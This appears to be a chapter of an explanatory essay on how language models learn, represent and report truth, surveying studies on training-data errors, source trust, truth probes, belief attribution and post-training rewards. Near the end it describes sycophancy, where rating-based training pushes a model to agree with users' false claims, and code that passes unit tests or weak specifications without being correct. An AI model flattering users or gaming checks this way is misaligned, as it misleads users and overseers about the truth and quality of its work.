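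Recalling a fact is closer to a weighted vote than to a simple count for a model. Passages that resemble the question influence the answer more than less similar ones do. Post-training for accuracy can also increase the influence of the kinds of text that led to correct answers. If an archive page counts three times as much as a travel blog, thirty archive pages giving 1931 outweigh fifty blogs giving 1932, by 90 to 50. On this account, a model resembles a forecast that combines many people's opinions. It can outperform most individuals on a wide range of subjects while doing worse than a specialist on any one of them, and it fails when nearly everybody is wrong.

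The account is a simplification. A model may correctly answer that Dwight Eisenhower was born before George Orwell by combining their birth dates, even if nobody has ever compared them. It can also work through a calculation in writing before it answers, which can lead it to an answer that no text contains. The comparison with voting fits best when a model answers immediately from memory.

### Random errors and consistent errors

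Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how the kind of error affects what a model learns. Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, including arithmetic, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, so a model could not identify the correct solution by how often it appeared. The errors were random in one version of the data, while in another a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions to problems of the same type.

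Researchers usually test models trained on a mix of correct and incorrect solutions by pairing the correct solution to a problem with one wrong solution and checking which the model gives more probability. This test exaggerates how strongly a model favours the truth. Suppose the error in a problem could take twelve forms, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50 per cent and each wrong one about 4 per cent. The correct solution wins every comparison, even though the model has only reproduced the proportions in its training data.

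Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error-generating program could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …].

A model that reproduces the mixture scores exactly 50 per cent on this measure, however many forms the error can take.

| Number of weights | Random errors: pairwise test | Random errors: share of the correct solution | One false rule: share of the correct solution |
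|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59.0 per cent of the probability against random errors. This is a real preference, since the training data contained equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, and a second set of problems gave almost the same figure, 59.4 per cent. But it is only 9 points above an even split, whereas the pairwise test suggests a preference 37 points above it.

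Small models assign some probability to solutions that never appeared in training, so the low figures for the smaller models do not mean that they favoured errors. Krestnikov also trained models on related problems without any errors, and the smallest still assigned about 36 per cent of its probability to wrong solutions. This effect could hide a slight preference for the truth in the smaller models, but the experiment gives no evidence of one.

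When the errors all followed a single false rule, models of every size favoured the correct solution between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent of the time. The wrong solutions were slightly shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to get higher probability because the model has fewer tokens to predict. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the figures rose to between 46.7 and 49.3 per cent. These models learned the false rule about as well as the true one.

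#### What Krestnikov withdrew

Krestnikov had started from the idea that training favours whatever is easiest to compress. A model can store one correct rule and use it for thousands of problems, but it has to memorise random errors one by one. On this view, training should reject a complicated false rule more strongly than a simple one. Two experiments at first seemed to confirm it:

- Krestnikov replaced one false rule with two and chose between them at random for each problem. The pairwise score jumped from 47 to 79 per cent. The share of the correct solution hardly moved, from 47.9 to 47.8 per cent.
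- Krestnikov made a single false rule more complicated by having it draw on a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. In the largest model, the correct solution's share against the one wrong solution in the data rose from 55.6 to 71.8 per cent. Against all the wrong solutions that the rule could have produced, it fell from 55.6 to 51.3 per cent.

In both experiments, the model only became less certain which wrong solution to expect, and comparing the truth with a single wrong solution made this uncertainty look like an advantage for the truth. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that complicated falsehoods are at a greater disadvantage. Two other claims from the earlier version of the paper were also withdrawn, that models prefer the truth at every size and that they favour a single false rule over the truth. Krestnikov had inferred the last claim from shares below 50 per cent, which the difference in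 length explains.

The second experiment also produced an exception to the main result. With a table of only one number, the false rule adds the same amount to the first multiplication in every problem, so the error is completely consistent. Yet the largest model still favoured the correct solution 55.6 per cent of the time, and the smallest 62.6 per cent. The rule affected only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why it fared worse against the correct solution than the other rules did.

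Another experiment suggests that the effect of errors in training text depends on whether a model can predict them. Krestnikov let a digit in the problem determine which wrong solution appeared. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, the share of the correct solution was 43 to 45 per cent when this pattern was easy to learn and 54 to 57 per cent when the errors were random. The correct solution still got more probability than the error that the digit indicated. The share may have been lower because these models were less sure of their arithmetic, not because they had moved towards the false pattern.

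#### How the errors affect answers

The models' own answers differed more than their probabilities did. Krestnikov had each model write its likeliest solution to 500 problems and checked the solutions with mathematical software. Among models with 86 million weights, those trained on random errors solved 52.8 per cent and those trained on a single false rule solved 35.5 per cent. At 12 million weights the figures were 46.7 and 31.7 per cent, although the probabilities did not favour the truth at that size. One would expect this result from a vote, because when the errors are random, their half of the votes is split among many candidates, and the correct solution can come first without gaining any probability.

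Outnumbering the truth also had different effects in the two cases. When each correct solution came with four different random errors, it made up only 20 per cent of the data but still held 36 per cent of the probability. When 60 per cent of solutions followed a single false rule, the models favoured the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs, and when 80 per cent did, in 90 per cent of pairs. (The pairwise test is fair here because a single rule produces only one wrong solution per problem.)

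The pattern for consistent errors also held in ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced words consistently in paragraphs from Wikipedia, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text favoured the true version of a new paragraph only 46 to 49 per cent of the time.

All these models are far smaller than commercial ones, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. The false rules were also unusual because nothing else in the data contradicted them, whereas a claim that the earth is flat conflicts with flight times, satellite photographs and the seasons in Australia. That falsehood might be harder to fit for a larger model that connects these subjects. But many false beliefs have few such connections. For example, a wrong date for a bridge may conflict only with the correct date.

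### Can training teach a model which sources to trust?

When false answers outnumber the true one in the training text, a model can still learn the true one, but only if training gives better sources more weight. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) describes a two-stage experiment that tests whether this happens without anyone labelling the sources as good or bad.

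The researchers replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases such as "xyz". In the first stage, they trained an existing language model further on definitions, which linked aliases to people, and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition started with one of two random strings of letters, here called tag A and tag B. The answers about an alias fitted the person named in its definition if the definition had tag A, but not if it had tag B. For example, if a definition with tag A linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answers about xyz fitted Cleopatra.

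In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, some with tag A and some with tag B, with no questions and answers to show which definitions were right. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered more accurately if the definition had tag A, so it had learned more from the source that had been reliable before. The tags had no meaning of their own, so the difference must have come from the first stage.

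The effect was small but statistically significant, and it was stronger in larger models. The researchers also varied the tags' reliability. When 95 per cent of the definitions with tag A were right and 95 per cent of those with tag B were wrong, the model absorbed the false definitions from A more than the true ones from B. Similarly, people may believe a rare mistake in a newspaper that is usually right.

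When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had not seen before than on definitions with tag A, and this result remains unexplained. The data were also artificial, so the experiment shows that training can produce this kind of selectiveness, but not how much of it training on ordinary web text produces.

In this experiment, a definition counted as "reliable" if it agreed with the other text the model trained on. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could appear to support one another. A model might then learn to rely on the sources that spread them.

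Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found direct evidence that agreement with the majority is what matters. They trained Meta's LLaMA 2 language model on biographies of 1,000 fictional people, with two conflicting biographies in different styles for each person. After training, the model favoured facts from newspaper-style text over those from novel-style text 64 per cent of the time, and facts from well-spelled text over those from badly spelled text 60 per cent of the time.

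To find out where such preferences come from, the researchers attributed some of the facts to invented newspapers. When other texts supported both groups of newspapers equally, the model showed almost no preference between them. When more texts supported one group, the model also favoured that group's facts about other people, even where nothing else in the data supported either version. The researchers could also weaken or reverse preferences the model had acquired in pretraining.

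Judging sources by how well they agree with each other works well if most writers on a subject are right. A model could learn from chemistry, where careful sources largely agree, that text in the style of a scientific report deserves more weight, and this might help it with a disputed question elsewhere. But if most texts about a miracle cure come from its sellers, those texts will agree with the majority, and a model that judges sources by agreement would give them more weight.

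### Conflicting sources in the prompt

Many systems also retrieve documents before they answer, and the documents may disagree. These documents go into the model's prompt and don't change its weights, but the model may use what it learned about sources in training to judge them. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models could often tell good sources from bad ones but used this ability inconsistently.

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, gave models documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters. In one task, the only document with an answer was an untrustworthy one, such as fan fiction that mentioned an agency's budget. The models had instructions to ignore such sources and to answer "I don't know" if they had nothing reliable. Every model failed more than 35 per cent of the time, and most repeated the unreliable answer almost every time. When asked, all of them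 could correctly say which sources were better. They did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one, and models that reasoned in writing before answering did best.

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a real news outlet had given a different figure and asked it to answer again. The outlets varied in popularity and in how reliable media monitors had rated them. The amount a model changed its answer was almost uncorrelated with the outlet's reliability (a correlation of 0.03) or its popularity (0.07).

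When the researchers asked the models to rate the outlets first, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with the monitors' ratings, so the models could identify reliable outlets to some extent. Asking for a rating also made them take reliability more into account, though far from fully. Newer and larger models were better at accepting figures closer to the truth, but no better at distinguishing reliable outlets from unreliable ones. GPT-5, the most recent model in the study, kept 92 per cent of its correct answers when an outlet contradicted them. This is reassuring when a model already has the right answer, but people mostly want a system to search when it doesn't.

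In other settings, the name of a source strongly affects which text a model prefers. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on pairs of texts with the same content but different sources. Some preferences were sensible. The models favoured the New England Journal of Medicine in 96 per cent of comparisons about medical papers, but in only 19 per cent of those about computer vision. Other preferences depended on how the name was written. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 per cent of the time under its full name, but only 53 per cent under its social media handle. Telling models to disregard the source made little difference.

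A name is only a rough guide to reliability, so researchers have also given models an explicit track record. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026), two villagers forecast a river's level for twenty weeks, and one is right 18 times and the other 10. All six models relied more on the better forecaster for new forecasts. Five also gave more credence to that villager's explanations of other local events, such as blaming goat pens for a summer fever, but the effect almost disappeared when the villager blamed spirits. The models evidently used the record, although skill at forecasting a river is weak evidence that someone can identify the cause of a fever.

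Models can also mishandle a simple statement of how reliable a source is. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), the prompt named one option in a multiple-choice question as a source's prediction and stated how often that source was right. Both models tested moved towards that option even when the stated reliability was 0 per cent, which is a good reason to reject it. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found large differences between models. As the stated reliability of a mistaken source rose from 20 to 90 per cent, the rate at which Google's Gemma followed it rose from 1.3 to 58.6 per cent, while a Claude model's rate rose from 2.6 to 20.3 per cent. Gemma's higher rate is not necessarily worse, because it is reasonable to follow a source that is supposedly right nine times out of ten.

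#### Repetition and credibility

Condorcet's theorem implies that hearing a witness twice should count for no more than hearing them once. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested in *Whose Facts Win?* whether 13 models treat repetition this way. They gave each model two tables with conflicting facts about a fictional person, place or organisation, and attributed the tables to fictional sources. Most models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users.

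The researchers then set one table from a government agency against tables from social media users, in three arrangements:

| Evidence against the government agency | Average shift in probability | Which side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 34 points | the users |
| two users, named together above one table | 6 points | the agency |
| one user, whose table appears twice | 30 points | the user |

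The models responded mainly to the number of copies of a table. Repeating one user's table reversed their preference, while adding a second user made little difference unless the table appeared again. A second user should count for something, since the two may have checked separately. People also tend to find a statement more believable after hearing it again, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

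Instructions to assess credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order of preference. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small version of Gemma to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and also instructed it to consider the sources. Together, these reduced the influence of repetition by almost 80 per cent, and the model kept most of its preference for sourced over unsourced information. However, the repeated tables were exact copies, which a retrieval system could delete. Sixty paraphrases of one encyclopedia article are harder to recognise as coming from a single source, and the researchers do not know whether their method would work on paraphrases.

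## Do models represent truth, and are they trained to tell it?

If a model favours a claim because the prompt contains it twice, the claim may be true, but its truth is not why the model favours it. Some philosophers think all chatbot output is like this. They accept that many answers are true, but object that the system produces answers without regard to whether they are true.

### The charge of indifference

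The objection borrows an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay "On Bullshit". Frankfurt distinguishes liars, who have to pay attention to the truth because they want to hide it, from bullshitters, who do not care whether what they say is true so long as it serves their purpose. In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful. The town's charm may come from its natural resources instead, but the politician neither knows nor cares, and only wants to sound sincere. The remark could also be true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's explanation that bullshit need not be false, because what bullshitters misrepresent is what they are up to.

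Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that the term fits ChatGPT. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what one is doing. Their argument that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind runs roughly as follows:

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it does not.
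2. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths.
3. If it has some, they reflect its design, which is to produce text that reads like human writing. So it does not intend to convey truths in this case either.
4. Whatever produces statements without intending to convey truths is indifferent to whether they are true.
5. Therefore ChatGPT is indifferent to whether its statements are true.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater concede that if people are right more often than chance, true sentences will tend to be more likely continuations of a text than false ones, so ChatGPT will also be right more often than chance. They reply that good human bullshit also contains some truth, which helps make it convincing. They also dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests that something unusual happens when a model outputs a falsehood, although the same process produces its true statements.

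They are more tentative about hard bullshit. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, they think training can give a model functions, much as selection does. But they suggest that the model's function is to pass for a normal participant in a conversation, not to track facts, and that this amounts to misleading people about what they are talking to. The two sides disagree about what training selects for, which depends partly on how developers train a particular model.

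### Can something without a mind be indifferent?

Fisher thinks the comparison with bullshitters is broadly right but doubts that Frankfurt's definition applies directly to machines. Indifference may be a state of mind, which a mindless system cannot have. Even if indifference is only the absence of concern, a bullshitter has to say something, and stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" have not said anything.

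Fisher therefore proposes a definition that does not mention minds. A model bullshits if it responds to a request for facts with a statement that it has not first assessed for truth. By this definition, a model can bullshit but need not. In October 2023, Fisher gave ChatGPT a prompt about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. The reply described his misstep, the laughing onlookers and the photographers who captured the scene. In November, the same prompt produced the reply that there was no record of such an incident. To Fisher, ChatGPT seemed to have started checking its possible answers. But developers might instead have trained it to deny knowledge of unfamiliar stories, and a single prompt cannot show which happened.

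Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that we can't infer how a system works from what its training rewards. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, yet people came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped. Tracking the truth might likewise help a model predict text. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, objects on more practical grounds that such critiques in higher education undermine efforts to reduce the harm chatbots do there and obscure what the technology could offer.

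The most interesting version of the charge that language models produce bullshit is that nothing in the process that produces an answer distinguishes true statements from false ones. This is a claim about mechanism, and researchers can test it by looking inside the models. As a claim about intentions, the charge tells us little, because a thermometer does not intend to convey truths either, and nobody calls its readings bullshit. It cannot be a claim about reliability, since Hicks, Humphries and Slater allow that bullshit can often be true.

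### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using only a model's internal activity. Researchers run statements they know to be true or false through the model, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Ecuador". At some layer, or stage of the computation, they record the vector for a token, usually the last one, and train the probe on these vectors. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to working out from a brain scan whether somebody believes a claim.

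Most probes are linear. They multiply each number in the vector h by a weight, add up the results and add a constant:

score = h · θ + β.

A positive score means "true" and a negative score means "false". The list of weights, θ, corresponds to a direction in the space of possible vectors. A simple way to find this direction is to subtract the average vector for false statements from the average vector for true ones.

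Suppose the vectors have only two numbers (real ones have thousands), and true statements average (4, 1) and false ones (2, 3). The difference, θ, is (2, −2). The point halfway between the averages is (3, 2), and β = −2 gives it a score of zero. The probe classifies a new statement with the vector (5, 2) as true because it scores 10 − 4 − 2 = 4, and one with the vector (3, 4) as false because it scores 6 − 8 − 2 = −4.

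Researchers then try the probe on statements it did not train on. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on true and false statements about the languages people speak. A linear classifier was right more than 95 per cent of the time at every middle and late layer. As with Othello-GPT, a further test is needed to find out whether the model uses this information.

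### Why prediction might produce a truth signal

If false statements tend to occur together, detecting one helps a model predict the next. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of a text that calls the moon landing a hoax. Its writer is more likely than most to add that the earth is flat, so a model that classifies the first claim as false can give the second a higher probability.

To check whether falsehoods cluster, they used a corpus of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked which events happened. About 2.1 per cent of the mentions were of events that certainly did not happen. If these were spread at random, both mentions in a pair from the same article would be of such events about 4 times in 10,000, but the actual figure was 9 in 10,000.

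However, these labels do not mark writers' mistakes. In "The minister did not resign", the resignation is an event that did not happen, but the sentence may well be true. The corpus therefore shows that denials cluster, which is only indirect evidence that errors do. Conspiracy websites would be a better place to look for clusters of errors.

Ravfogel and colleagues also built a set of artificial training texts in which falsehoods cluster. Each text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "Churchill's nationality, British, France's capital, Paris". Both attributes are correct in a share ρ of the texts and random in the rest. A model that has memorised the facts can therefore use the first attribute to predict whether the second will be correct.

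One can work out how much this helps. Let there be N possible attributes, where N is very large. A model that ignores the first attribute does best by giving the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ and each of the others about (1 − ρ)/N. Its penalty is −log ρ on a true text and log N − log(1 − ρ) on a false one. A model that uses the first attribute can be certain of the second in a true text, for a penalty of 0. In a false text it can only spread its probability evenly, for a penalty of log N. It saves −log ρ on the true texts and −log(1 − ρ) on the false ones, so the average saving is

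H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

This is the entropy of ρ, which measures how uncertain one is about whether a text is true before reading it.

| Share of true texts | Saving on a true text | Saving on a false text | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0 | no such texts | 0 |

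Tracking truth helps a model most when half the texts are false, and does not help when all of them are true. In the experiments, even the small benefit when 99 per cent of texts were true was enough for a model to learn to do it. A one-layer transformer memorised the facts within its first 1,000 batches of examples. After about 7,500 batches, its internal activity fairly suddenly began to separate true texts from false ones, and it became less certain of the correct attribute after a false text. When every text was true, this separation did not appear in the transformer, although it did appear in an even simpler model with some parts fixed in advance.

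The network compares the subject and attribute with memorised facts by combining their vectors. If the pair matches a fact, the vectors largely cancel out and leave a short vector. Normalisation then rescales all vectors to the same length, which magnifies what is left of the short ones. As a result, the model predicts the next attribute with more confidence after a true statement than after a false one.

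In this model, the "true" attribute is the one that occurs most often with its subject, so identifying it requires no contact with the world. If most web pages gave the wrong year for a bridge, a signal based on frequency would mark the wrong year as true. Ravfogel and colleagues have therefore explained how a model could learn to separate statements that fit most of its training text from those that do not, a distinction that tracks truth only as well as the text does.

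Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for similar behaviour in Llama 3 8B. The model gave a statement's correct ending a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. They then took the difference between the model's average vectors for true and false statements and added a multiple of it to the model's activity at one layer. This tended to make the correct ending more probable, even after false sentences. So the direction their probe found affects what the model outputs, which is evidence against the claim that nothing in the mechanism distinguishes truth from falsehood. They do not suggest that Llama computes this distinction in the same way as their small network.

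### Does a probe detect truth or something that goes with it?

To train a probe, researchers need statements whose truth is beyond dispute, but such statements tend to share other properties. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that they may be easy to verify online, or accepted by most Westerners. A probe that detected one of these properties instead of truth would score just as well. But it would be misleading on contested questions, such as whether taking vitamins benefits most people, where people would most like to know what a model represents as true.

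In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann found an even simpler problem. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes on claims such as "Penguins can fly", but their data contained no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added some, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. A true claim has a false negation, so these probes were not detecting truth.

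In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, they propose four requirements for counting an internal state as something like a belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- accuracy: on subjects where one would expect the model to have true beliefs, the state should usually match the facts;
- coherence: the state should fit together logically, so that a model which represents "Paris is in France" as true represents "Paris is not in France" as false;
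- uniformity: the same way of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and everything else;
- use: the state should help to determine what the model outputs.

No single requirement is enough to identify a model's beliefs. Many things other than the model's own beliefs are coherent, such as what most Westerners believe. Requiring accuracy is a compromise. A model trained on bad data could have reasonable beliefs that are mostly false, but it is much easier to test whether a belief is true than whether it is reasonable.

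Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, ran a broader set of tests on common probes, using 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion weights. They used statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, each in affirmative and negated form. They added statements about things that do not exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A model cannot have learned whether these are true, so a probe should classify them as "neither".

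The usual probes did moderately well on the kind of statement they were trained on and worse on other kinds. They often classified statements about invented cities or medicines as true or false with high confidence. Asking the models directly was also unreliable because they tended to overuse one answer. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, answered "false" too often.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad attribute the failures to three assumptions: that true and false are opposite ends of one line, that a model's knowledge matches the researchers' labels, and that the last token holds the relevant information. They built another probe that examines every token in a statement and learns separate directions for "true", "false" and "neither". It worked better on new subjects than the other probes, and its directions for "true" and "false" were far from exact opposites.

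To test whether the models used these directions, the researchers cut statements off just before the decisive word, as in "The city of Riga is in". They then shifted the model's activity along the "true" direction and measured whether the probability of "Latvia" rose more than that of a random word. On a standardised scale, the extra effect was 0.44 for their probe and 0.16 for a probe that subtracts averages. A third probe, designed to handle negation, reached 0.41 even though it worked poorly on other subjects. A direction can therefore affect a model's output without being a general representation of truth.

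These results support the claim that models of this size contain signals that separate true statements from false ones and influence what the models output, but several popular methods for finding such signals pick out something less general. The tests also used only simple English statements, each about two things. Because invented names are unfamiliar, the "neither" signal may partly reflect a model's failure to recognise them.

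The evidence on coherence depends on whether the probabilities come from a model's own reports or from its internal activity. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a finding by Freedman and Toni that the probabilities models report for claims break basic rules of probability. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used the probe for true, false and neither to estimate such probabilities from internal activity. In twelve models, the estimates were seldom exactly coherent but typically came close, needing an adjustment of only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject, to become coherent.

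### Confusing what someone believes with what is true

Tracking the truth of a claim is different from tracking who believes it. A doctor whose patient says "I believe the neighbours are poisoning me" has to record that the patient believes this, whether or not it is true. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) introduced a test of whether models can make this distinction. In one task, a user says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?", and the right answer is yes even if X is false.

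*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, the published version of the study by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, reports results for 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy in acknowledging a speaker's own belief fell from 98.2 per cent when the belief was true to 64.4 per cent when it was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90 to 14.4 per cent. A Nature Asia press release (2025) reports that models from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6 per cent for older models. The newer models had almost no trouble when the belief was somebody else's, as in "Mary believes that X".

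Some newer models still make this mistake. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the test on ten open models, including several from the Qwen 3.5 family released in 2026. The table shows how often six of the ten correctly confirmed a belief.

| Model | True belief | False belief | False belief, with an instruction not to check facts |
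|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92% | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 25% | 66% |

Gemma 3 and Llama 3 are older than Qwen 3.5, so newer models are not always better. The instruction in the last column told models to answer the question about the user's belief and not to check facts, which nearly eliminated the errors in most of them. These models could do the task, but without the instruction they often answered a different question.

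The models' written reasoning suggests the same. In one case, a user believed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B's reasoning stated that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, and concluded that the user did not believe the false claim. Answers about false beliefs were right 25 per cent of the time when the reasoning checked the facts and 76 per cent of the time when it did not.

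The gap between true and false beliefs also varied with wording. Averaged over the ten models, it was 28 points for "I believe", 50 for "I vaguely remember" and −14 for "I seriously doubt". Nguyen and Salim did not test closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* uses a different test, about what the characters in a conversation believe, and reports a strict score of 67.4 for GPT-5.5 and 87.5 for people. The best model in 2023 scored 12.3.

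These models went wrong because they checked a fact when the user wanted something else, which counts against the charge that they are indifferent to truth. If they took no account of whether Urban III called the First Crusade, their answers would not depend on it.

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves can be true. The usual explanation is that speakers who assert the first half commit themselves to believing it, and the second half denies that belief. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on such sentences. The models mostly recognised the absurdity, but were much more willing to accept the sentence from a pupil who was reading its first half aloud from a worksheet, and so not asserting it.

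But the models did not seem to reach these judgements by working out what a speaker would say. The researchers described a woman, Robin, who has evidence that something is true but believes that it is false. When asked what Robin could say, the models chose only the denial, yet when asked who might have said Moore's sentence, they included her. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in their reasoning more than 89 per cent of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences. A model's ability to describe the rule that speakers should vouch for what they say is therefore no evidence that its own output follows the rule.

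### What human ratings reward

Whether a truth signal makes a model's answers truthful depends on what training rewards. When post-training uses human ratings, a second model is often trained to predict them and then supplies most of the ratings. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that such methods make models better at telling users what they want to hear. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with a user at the expense of the truth.

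An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone wanting it. A user writes that a bridge opened in 1932, when in fact it opened in 1931. Raters compare an answer that corrects the date with one that accepts it. A share c of them look the date up and prefer the correction. Of the others, 80 per cent prefer the answer that agrees with the user. The correction then wins a share of the comparisons equal to

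c + 0.2(1 − c).

If 30 per cent of raters look the date up, the correction wins 44 per cent of the time, and training pushes the model towards agreeing with the user. For the correction to win more than half the time, more than 37.5 per cent of raters must check. On a subject where few raters could find the answer, the share who check might be close to zero. The same model could therefore learn to correct users' mistakes about capital cities but agree with their mistakes about tax law.

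Nguyen and Salim note that sycophancy is nearly the opposite of the mistake in their belief test. A sycophantic model agrees with a user's false claim, whereas the models they tested disputed the claim when the user had asked only about a belief. Rewarding agreement less would therefore not necessarily fix both problems.

Some of a model's answers change more easily than others when a user disagrees. Dies and colleagues looked for an explanation in how a claim fits with the rest of what the model represents. Suppose a model gives "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" the same high probability, but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as a possibility. The claim that Oslo is in Norway is then more fragile. To measure this, they took the statements from a set that the model did not reject and counted how many left the original claim's probability above a threshold when the model evaluated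 the two together.

In the typical model, this measure of stability averaged 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The researchers then challenged the models repeatedly, comparing claims with similar probabilities but different stability. In 83 per cent of the combinations of model and subject, the model shifted more on the less stable claims. A persistent user may therefore change a model's confident answer even when the user is wrong.

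### What tests and proof checkers reward

Developers can avoid relying on raters' preferences when a program can check the answer. For code, they write unit tests, which run a function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. For mathematics, they can use a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules. Somebody still chooses the criterion, but confident or flattering wording does not help an answer pass, as it can with human raters.

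The reward still favours passing the check. Suppose a function has to identify leap years, and the tests use 2023, 2024 and 2028. A function that calls every year divisible by four a leap year passes all three tests but is wrong about 2100. If the developers add 2100 to the tests, a function that treats 2100 as a special case will pass but be wrong about 2200.

Proof checkers are much stricter, since they establish a result for every case it covers. But they cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, someone who wants to prove that a sorting program works might state only that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this statement, and the proof would be correct.

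Neither kind of reward applies directly to answers that nobody rated or checked. Suppose developers reward a model for correct answers about capitals. The model could earn the reward by giving the answer that best fits the evidence or by repeating what most texts say. These methods nearly always give the same answer about capitals, so the reward cannot favour one over the other. They give different answers about a miracle cure whose sellers wrote most of the text about it. Truth probes face the same difficulty, because researchers cannot use training examples with undisputed answers to separate truth from whatever usually accompanies it.

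Training may still help beyond the cases it covers. A model that has learned from failed code tests to recheck its work might also recheck a historical argument, and one that has learned to reject invented legal cases might also reject invented medical ones. But this depends on what the model learned, so researchers have to measure the effect on each new subject. No such habit can supply a fact missing from the training data, such as when a particular village school opened. Rewards for correct code may not even teach the model to leave that question unanswered, particularly if graders elsewhere gave credit for lucky guesses.

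## Which facts do models get wrong, and how far does training data explain it?

Language models rarely get Albert Einstein's birthday wrong but often get a village head teacher's wrong, because thousands of documents give Einstein's and perhaps one gives the head teacher's. Rarity in the training data accounts for many factual errors. Others come from false or outdated text, from tests that reward guessing, and from models failing to use facts they have learned.

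### Rare facts

In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were around 10,000.

Facts that many people write about might also be easier for models to get right for other reasons. To rule this out, the researchers removed the documents relevant to some questions from the training data and retrained a smaller model from scratch. Its accuracy on those questions fell, so the documents themselves had made a difference.

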